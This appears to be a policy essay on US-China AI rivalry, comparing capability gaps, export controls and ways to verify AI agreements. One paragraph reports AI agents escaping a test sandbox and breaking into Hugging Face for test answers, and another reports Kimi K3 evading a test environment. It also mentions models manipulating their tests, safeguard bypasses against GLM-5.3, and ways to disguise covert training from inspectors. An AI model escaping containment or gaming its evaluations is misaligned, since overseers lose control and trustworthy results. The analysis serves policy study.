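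Qing Yuan warns first of fake recordings of politicians, then of automated attacks on the water and electricity systems of several cities in 2026, then of weapons that shorten the time for decisions and could escalate a conflict through an algorithm's mistake, and finally of loss of control. American writers would recognize these dangers, but Qing Yuan does not mention their fear that an authoritarian country will take the lead. Qing Yuan instead raises inequality between rich and poor countries and the behavior of "certain countries" that impose export controls.

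According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Qing Yuan may also mean something vaguer than the English translation suggests. The original phrase is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. Yu (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research"), a Chinese finance column from August, instead uses *baozha* (爆炸), which plainly means an explosion, to describe the theory that AI could compress ten years of research into one by improving itself. Qing Yuan's statement about human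 survival is clear on either reading.

Two facts suggest the passage was deliberate. China's internet regulator had already posted an expert commentary about loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival. Eleven days after the essay appeared, Qiushi's website reissued the first part as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"). The shorter version keeps the warning but omits the complaints about export controls and clubs.

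Zhong Yan (2026) had been more eager to assign blame in July, in an article on Qiushi's website titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"). Zhong explains how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed some safety limits but did not allow them direct access to the internet. The agents found a way out, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of an examination room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

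Zhong blames America's market-led approach, arguing that it pays too little attention to safety. This explanation looked weaker a month later, when Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. As far as anyone has reported, Kimi did not attack another company, so its case is less serious, but Chinese and American developers evidently have the same technical problem. By November, Qing Yuan was writing about "frontier models" without saying which country had built them.

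One of Qing Yuan's practical proposals is to share tools for finding and tracing security flaws. The essay describes incidents in 2026 in which flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, as governments lost time because they had different rules for reporting such flaws. Washington and Beijing could fix this without agreeing on democracy or Taiwan.

Qing Yuan, however, wants the great powers to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Friedman wants them to start with dangerous hacking tools because he thinks time is short. Qing Yuan's approach is more likely to produce early agreements. But if models are already slipping out of human control, as Qing Yuan says, spending years on flood warnings first would lose valuable time.

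Quan Zhao's guest op-ed in The Jakarta Post, *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI* (2026), takes the more urgent view. Zhao argues that when the results could be systemic and irreversible, "preparation must precede certainty." The principle is sound, but it does not settle whether countries should prepare together. Someone who wants the United States to race China could also use it, since a permanent Chinese lead would be irreversible too.

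Officials in Beijing differ on which AI danger comes first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on September 13 that does not mention human extinction. Thorbecke (2026) explains in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen's main fear is that deepfakes and influence campaigns will damage social stability, followed by cyberattacks. The fear of cyberattacks had a recent basis, since researchers in California had just shown how AI tools could help them simulate a major breach of WeChat, the app that much of China depends on for daily life. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has dealt with the flaw.

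Chen's priorities help explain which kinds of cooperation are realistic. An American official would share Chen's worry about hackers but not necessarily the one about threats to social stability, which in China can include political speech that American law protects. Even on hacking, the two governments worry about different threats. Friedman fears a small gang with a laptop, while Chen singled out two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

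### How the claims compare with China's conduct

China's rules show that its concern about losing control of AI is more than a reply to Amodei. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the internet regulator's guidance raised the possibility of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to that scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle, according to The Straits Times. By October 2026, another framework warned that AI may develop a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

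The government has also begun to turn these ideas into instructions. In May 2026, regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August, a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. But Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside safety assessors without requiring them to, and unlike Anthropic, Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

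Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with any model they released over the previous year. Thorbecke, who takes both figures from the research group Concordia AI, concludes that Beijing should demand more from its own industry if it wants to help set the world's rules.

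Some Chinese developers are also pursuing the process that Qing Yuan fears. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The government's warnings about human survival have so far led to guidelines for agents, but not to limits on what developers may build.

A month before Qing Yuan condemned unilateral export controls, Beijing had drafted its own controls on AI technology. This undercuts the claim that only Washington treats AI as a strategic asset to keep from a rival. It does not make the American controls fair, however, and a country under restrictions has an obvious motive to respond in kind.

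Cyber operations are the hardest evidence to reconcile with talk of shared danger. Qing Yuan deplores criminals' attacks on water and electricity systems. By American accounts, the China-linked group Volt Typhoon targeted the same kinds of systems in the United States, and Chinese state-sponsored hackers ran the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Beijing denies such accusations. If Mundie is right that each government can already disrupt the other's networks, each can sincerely want to keep cyberweapons from criminals while keeping its own.

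## Is there one race, and who is ahead?

Friedman and the advocates of an American lead disagree about what to do, but both usually describe a single race between the United States and China to reach superintelligence. Several foreign-policy writers reject this view. They think the two countries are competing in multiple areas at once, and that each is ahead in some of them.

### Five races

Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Jim Mitre works at the RAND Corporation. They set out their view in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The Real AI Race*. As Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, summarize it, the two countries are competing to:

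- build the most capable models
- put AI to use in their armed forces and intelligence agencies
- spread AI through their economies
- supply the chips, data centers, models and technical standards that other countries use
- cut corners on safety, a "race to the bottom" that both should avoid

Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in building models but is in a much weaker position in other areas. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and some of its factories run around the clock without human workers. The Pentagon buys software slowly, while Beijing requires civilian companies to share technology with the military.

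In *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026), Kahl predicted that neither country would win outright. He expected American companies to keep the lead in the most advanced AI services, and Chinese companies to sell cheaper, slightly less capable systems around the world and build AI into machines and factories. He thought Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips made this outcome more likely, though Chinese models spread abroad even without the chips.

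Kyle Chan said on Ross Douthat's podcast in May 2026 that China's approach to AI was "quite different", and he explains the difference in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese developers concentrate on getting more out of each chip, persuading people and businesses to use AI, and putting it into physical products. Meanwhile, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

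In testimony to Congress in April, Chan attributed China's focus on practical uses of AI partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. That focus may last if Beijing prefers it, but if the shortage is the main reason, Chinese companies could switch to bigger and more ambitious models once they have the chips.

Dan Wang, a Stanford writer on Chinese technology, objects to the idea that the AI race has a finish line. His *2025 letter* (Wang, 2025) traces that idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead big enough for complete world domination. According to Transformer, this idea became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, and it helps explain the chip controls.

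Wang doubts that the first country to build superintelligence could keep it to itself. Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones, so the United States would probably lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its lead was immediately decisive. He prefers to talk about "winning the AI future", which includes generating more electricity, reviving manufacturing and helping companies use the technology.

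In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute replies that the example of the atomic bomb can support either view. He argues that the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but that coming second, third or fourth made less difference in the Cold War. The race metaphor therefore fits best if AI is a more important weapon than the bomb and the two countries are already in a struggle for survival.

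These critics show that the competition has several parts, but they may not be equally important. If the self-improvement loop Amodei describes begins, the country with the best models might overtake a rival that had led in robots, weapons and chips. Kahl and Mitre's list is a better guide if AI improves gradually.

### What Beijing and Chinese companies say they want

In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* called the idea of an escalating race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". The next year, after Chinese companies released Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, The Wire China published a rebuttal arguing that people had wrongly taken Beijing's interest in economic uses of AI as a sign that Chinese laboratories did not care about the frontier.

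In a 2017 plan, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). But China could meet that goal without trying to build superintelligence.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is more specific. It calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and in 2017 readers could safely take it that way. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the new plan lists general-purpose models separately, which makes that reading hard to defend. Qian also notes that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who works on AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a meeting Xi chaired.

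Even so, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. The plan's executive summary leaves AGI out, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 puts more weight on targets for using the technology.

Company leaders are less cautious. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal". Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* also cites his remarks as evidence about the state's goals, because the government builds computing centers and funds research while companies like Alibaba are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. Beijing therefore helps companies that want superintelligence, but it may not share their goal, since the same computing centers can also run hospital software.

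Chinese executives also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. The head of Zhipu, which makes GLM, described his route to it shortly before the company's IPO. Others are more modest in public. Justin Lin, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

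Many Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI through robots that repeatedly act in the physical world, observe the result and learn from it. American laboratories mostly hope that AI will write the code for better AI, which could happen quickly. The Chinese route would be much slower because robots take time to build and move, but it would make good use of China's factories and need less of the computing power that China lacks.

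But official speeches are a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories can do, because the laboratories also do the American kind of work, often without calling it a step toward AGI. Qian reports that a system at the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

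China's military programs provide clearer evidence of a race, but with a different goal. They support Kahl and Mitre's claim that the two countries are competing to put AI to military use. The DeepSeek-guided swarms of unmanned vehicles that Anthropic describes can be very dangerous without being close to superintelligent.

On this evidence, several Chinese companies want to build AGI or something beyond it. Their government supports them and is keeping the option open, but it has not publicly made superintelligence a national priority.

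### How many months behind

The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author. He used an index that puts old and new models on one scale. He took an open-weight model's score and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so China led the United States by about three months in open-weight models.

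Epoch AI tracks general ability with its own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Barry, did the same for hacking skills. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026.

| Source | Chinese or open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
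|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |

CAISI measured each gap as the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and the release of the American model it most resembled. Epoch AI's figures suggest that China is further behind in hacking than in general ability, whereas CAISI's suggest the opposite. The measured gap evidently depends as much on the test used as on the skill tested.

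One reason is that developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. On the nine public ones, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind. On the eight with secret questions, they were 8 to 10 months behind. Some developers may have trained their models on public questions, or very similar ones, which would make the models look better than they are.

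The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 had changed. The gap grows until a better open-weight model appears, then suddenly shrinks, so a writer can often get a larger or smaller number by choosing a different week.

Unreleased models make every figure uncertain. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A method that counts only publicly available models would have missed Mythos Preview. Chinese companies and military institutes may also have models that nobody outside has tested. The American lead could therefore be longer or shorter than three months, and neither government can be sure which.

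### Chips, electricity and adoption

Benchmarks measure how well a model answers a set of questions, but not how many copies of it a country can run. The American lead is much larger in that capacity. In November 2025, Kahl estimated that the United States and its companies had about 75 percent of the world's high-end computing power for AI, and China about 15 percent. The best chips made in China were 60 to 70 percent as good as the ones Nvidia was making in 2022. He concluded in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) that China was months behind in models but probably years behind in chips.

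His article two months later put the shares at roughly 70 and 10 percent. By these two estimates, the United States had five to seven times as much computing power as China. If both countries had an equally good AI programmer, American companies could run five to seven times as many copies of it, including copies that worked on the next model.

China can be close behind in models despite this because a laboratory needs far fewer chips to copy a discovery than to make it. It can distill a stronger model or use published methods. It still needs chips to serve millions of customers and to run the experiments that lead to new discoveries.

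China is ahead in electricity. According to Wang, its generating capacity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's in 2024. This extra capacity is of little help while China lacks enough chips to use it. But if China solves its chip problem, the United States may be unable to power its data centers as quickly as China can.

A lead in adoption is harder to express in months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year scored within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. A factory that wants AI to check its welds gains little from the last few percent and may care a great deal about price. A laboratory looking for a new way to break into a bank's computers might pay far more for the better model.

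### The new limit on rented chips

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close the loophole that let Chinese laboratories rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. Advanced AI chips for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now require a license, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

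Singapore's *Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

A delay like that would greatly widen the measured gap. Suppose a new Chinese model starts two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If a better one replaces it after six months, the gap peaks at about eight months. If the replacement takes a year, the gap peaks at about 14 months, which is within the range Anthropic wants for the American lead.

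This is close to a worst case for China. Other Chinese companies would probably release models in the meantime, Washington may grant some licenses, and smugglers will keep trying. How much the rule has slowed Moonshot won't be clear until at least the next major Kimi release.

### If the gap is three months, or two years

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman (2026) offer a way to think about how much a lead matters. They ask whether AI is heading toward superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy each advance, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and a policy that works in one may fail in another.

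A gap of three months suggests that copying is easy. This is a problem for the race-to-win argument, because a lead that short gives lasting power only if AI starts improving too fast for the other side to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman accept that even a narrow lead could be decisive on the way to superintelligence. Without such rapid improvement, China will soon have whatever America has, and Washington would do better to spend more on protecting its hospitals, power grids and banks.

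A short lead can still be valuable for defense. By late September 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. In the meantime, the defenders to whom Anthropic gave access had found more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but finding flaws before criminals do is useful if someone fixes them.

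The same episode supports the argument for building trust. Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview from the public, but it had no control over GLM-5.3. Using simple techniques, Anthropic's researchers got past that model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks. If China is only a few months behind, American caution can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it. Sullivan and Feldman think this shared danger could make an agreement with Beijing more likely, though still hard to enforce.

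With a two-year lead, the United States could do much more by itself, such as making its companies test their models for months and giving defenders far longer to prepare. Sullivan and Feldman write that if catching up is hard and China is not racing, Washington could "more comfortably exercise unilateral restraint". Advocates of racing to win would have the lead they wanted, but they could no longer use China as a reason to hurry.

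In that case, Friedman's claim that the two countries have no choice but to cooperate would be weaker, since for two years the most dangerous models would all be American. It would not be wrong, because China would eventually build such models too. A long lead might also frighten Beijing into acting before it fell further behind, as Niall Ferguson fears, so some reassurance would still be worthwhile.

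### What would show that Beijing seeks superintelligence

The best evidence of whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI would be how its government allocates scarce chips. Taking them from ordinary business uses and giving them to one or two laboratories for enormous training runs would be a real sacrifice for that goal. Foreign analysts could see some of this in budgets, construction and satellite images of data centers. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same data center can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

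A secret Politburo order that named superintelligence as a goal, set a date and put an official in charge would be nearly conclusive evidence of a national project. Greater secrecy would be weaker evidence, because Beijing might also tell Moonshot and DeepSeek to stop releasing their weights, or forbid leading researchers to travel, to protect commercial secrets or to keep hacking tools from criminals.

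An end to the chip shortage would test Chan's account. If China had plenty of advanced chips and still used most of them in factories, robots and everyday services, a lack of computing power could no longer explain that choice, and the case that Beijing prefers practical uses would be much stronger.

Any answer could quickly go out of date. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing "overnight".

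## Could an AI agreement be checked, and whom would it favor?

China is behind the United States in advanced chips and in the most capable AI models. Ferguson concludes that Beijing needs an agreement now, before Washington uses its advantage to attack first. Dodge and Hochberg, writing six weeks later, conclude from the same gap that an agreement would mainly help Beijing, which could slow everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

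Ferguson worries about what a frightened Chinese government might do, so he sees the American lead in AI as a risk to both countries, while Dodge and Hochberg see it as America's protection. They also disagree with him about whether China would honor an agreement. If China did not, Ferguson's détente would do little for the United States.

Even if both countries obeyed, the benefits would depend on the kind of limit. Suppose that China is six months behind:

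- A ceiling at the level of the best American model would stop American developers at once and let Chinese developers catch up in about six months. China would gain.
- A freeze would keep each country where it is. The United States would gain, and Beijing would have little reason to sign.
- A rule that both countries must test new models for dangerous abilities before release would delay both, so the gap might hardly change.

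Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right about a ceiling but not about every limit. But China could gain from all three limits if it cheated, and most of Dodge and Hochberg's case depends on cheating.

### The case against a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to more or less obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it. In China, they argue, the Communist Party would make sure that companies did not obey. They say Beijing already treats trade agreements this way, using them to enter foreign markets while protecting its own.

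Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors would have nothing useful to inspect. A single model can help with a lawyer's brief, a phishing scam and a protein design on the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". Countries compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they think none of these is suited to inspections or caps.

Cooperation could even spread the danger. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a policy of sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg expect China's World AI Cooperation Organization to similarly pass technology to China and its allies, while its rules delay the United States.

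Instead, they want Washington to deny China the means to compete. They would apply strict export controls to chips, rented computing, software, intellectual property and the movement of skilled people, and extend the controls to Russia, Iran and North Korea. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these resources has a "half-life" of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten.

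But this plan needs inspections too, because nobody can enforce a ban on renting chip time without monitoring it. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organizations had sought restricted chips through cloud services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, and for what, but provide no way to do so.

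In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to check where chips are, who is using them and for what purpose. They think companies and auditors could set up these checks with the US government in about a year, and that the checks could help monitor international agreements as well as chip exports.

Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a leaky export ban still slows China somewhat, whereas a leaky treaty would slow only the United States. This is their best argument for preferring denial, but it is much weaker if inspectors could catch cheating large enough to matter.

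### What the broken treaties show

Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Both countries did cheat, though the details of each case matter.

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's armed forces. As Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, other governments knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have solved that problem. The winners had also forced the treaty on Germany, which had little interest in preserving it.

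The Soviet record on arms treaties is mixed. Moscow's worst violation was its secret biological weapons program, which broke a treaty that provided for no inspections. Moscow also built a radar station at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. American satellites spotted the station in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the station down.

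By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases and stay continuously outside a missile factory in each country. The two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

Governments may accept inspections only for weapons they are already willing to give up, so compliance with an inspected treaty doesn't prove that inspections prevent cheating. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests fits that argument. As War on the Rocks notes, it left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

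Dodge and Hochberg also complain that arms control limited what the United States could learn about the weapons it was trying to regulate, but the country often learned more through inspections. New START allowed American inspectors to make up to 18 visits a year to Russian sites. Inspectors in Chinese data centers would probably give Washington information that its spies could not easily get.

Beijing would gain information about American companies too. Secrets are harder to protect in AI inspections than in missile inspections, because an inspector with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the model itself. Any system of checks would have to prevent that.

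### How checking would work

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) recounts that US vice president JD Vance, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know what to do because China might not pause. That concern is a reason why verification matters.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments could check AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Owners would first declare their data centers and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centers are not also doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. All four checks would need to be strong, because a sensible cheater would look for the weakest one.

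#### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to track because the industry depends on a few companies, such as TSMC, ASML and the three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center, count the chips there and install cameras to check that they stay.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread training across many data centers and may not need one large site.

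Chips that buyers already own are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest.

China's own chips would require separate checks. Tracking TSMC's output would not cover the chips Huawei makes with Chinese factories, so inspectors would need access to those factories as well.

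#### Checking reports of large training runs

A treaty could require developers to report any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Governments have already written thresholds of this kind. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. An American rule used 10²⁶, but the Trump administration canceled it before it took effect, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

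The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that reports are not enough by themselves. To test a report, inspectors could ask for copies of the model that the developer saved at different points in training. They would pick one at random, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and see whether the result matched the next copy. Both governments could guard the computers used for the test, which would release only a pass or fail to protect the model.

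This method can expose a false account of a declared training run, but it can't detect a run that was kept secret. The threshold is also becoming less effective. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the initial stage of training used to take 90 to 99 percent of the computing, but models now gain more of their ability from later training, distillation and data made by other models. Rules often don't count some of this work, so a capable model could stay below the reporting threshold.

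#### Watching known data centers

An inspector may be able to detect training with a power meter. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and the data center's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Power use does not follow such a regular cycle when chips are answering users' questions.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated power readings. A meter taking at least two readings a second caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

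They then tried eight ways to hide the training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model.

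These are impressive results for such a simple device, but nobody has tried the method at a real data center with many chips. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so running it every day at 100 sites would produce about 37 false alarms a year. Each would need an explanation, which might be hard to believe during a crisis.

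Other devices could record the data moving between chips or in and out of a data center, and inspectors could compare that record with the owner's account. Chips could also log their own activity, but Baker and colleagues expect the current security features to be hackable. Chinese buyers who already fear backdoors in American chips would also have reason to distrust a built-in monitor.

Employees are another source of information. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers without any new technology, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well this would work. Its success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. An engineer who exposed a secret state project in China would take an enormous personal risk.

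### A worked example of a hidden run

Suppose that a treaty requires governments to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and that one government secretly uses 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory. If training achieves 40 percent of that, the chips together perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The run would take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. The data center would draw about 10 megawatts of electricity throughout. With more chips the run would finish sooner but be harder to hide:

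| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 289 days | Cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a shipping container |

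The power figures and visible signs are based on Koopmanschap and Barten, who describe a computer program that searched satellite images for data centers. It found all the data centers in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of those below. The secret site is right at that limit, and the government could make it harder to find by disguising the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

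The government could also divide the chips among ten buildings, each with cooling that would look ordinary from above. Training would be slower because the buildings would have to exchange data over long distances. Electricity records would not help much, since many ordinary businesses use a megawatt. Inspectors would have to notice the missing chips or find someone willing to talk.

The missing chips would be easy to overlook because the project needs only about one in every 2,000 of the world's leading AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents have already been smuggled into China, which would be enough for 66 such projects.

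If the government instead hid the run inside a declared data center, the power meter would be the main obstacle. A disguise that required 93 to 267 percent more computing would lengthen the run from 289 days to between 558 and 1,061 days, and a rival could have released several better models by then.

Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a government that tried to train a frontier model quickly, but a much lower chance of catching one that worked slowly on a smaller project. Their job will get harder as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. If a new method needed only a tenth of the operations to build the same model, the 10,000 chips could finish in a month.

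Baker and colleagues accept that no such agreement could hold back a particular ability forever, but they think verification could give governments time to understand new models and prepare defenses before the technology spreads. Mythos Preview showed that even a few months' warning can be useful.

### What is ready and what cannot be checked

A government could set up whistleblower programs and ask for visits to data centers now, but the technical methods need more work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that governments could probably verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that cheaters could probably get around verification devices until engineers have built and tested better ones.

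*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot check, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. This is crude, but confirming that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what a working chip is doing. Switching chips off would also shut down useful services, so governments would probably accept the requirement only if they were very frightened.

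Chips, data centers and electricity are physical, so Dodge and Hochberg are wrong that AI offers nothing to inspect. But they are right that inspectors would struggle to control how people use a model once it exists. For example, a company could train its model legally in a declared data center, then let a spy agency use it to break into foreign networks.

Limits on research would also be difficult to check because a small team can develop an idea with few chips and take it elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including ways to look for covert projects, but a small research project does not need the cooling towers that can reveal a large data center.

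The same difficulty affects promises about weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in November 2026 that AI should not launch major military strikes by itself, but that neither government explained how this would work. An inspector could examine a missile launcher and still not know whether its software would wait for a human order a week later.

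Interest in verification extends beyond the United States. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together Chinese and Western researchers and calls for joint work on methods that both countries could trust. It does not claim that a complete system is ready.

Good verification could also give China access to chips it wants. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how its exported chips were used, it could replace some sweeping bans with narrower rules. Chinese hospitals and businesses could then buy chips that Washington now withholds for fear of military use. Dodge and Hochberg would object that the same chips have both civilian and military uses, so the checks would have to come before the sales.

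### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Wagman doubts that the two countries will trust each other or agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. She thinks they could still agree on what would be catastrophic for both, such as AI that copies itself without permission or helps someone make a biological weapon.

The parties would agree in advance on warning signs, rather than on a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. These signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could be developed, developers would have to slow or pause particular kinds of work.

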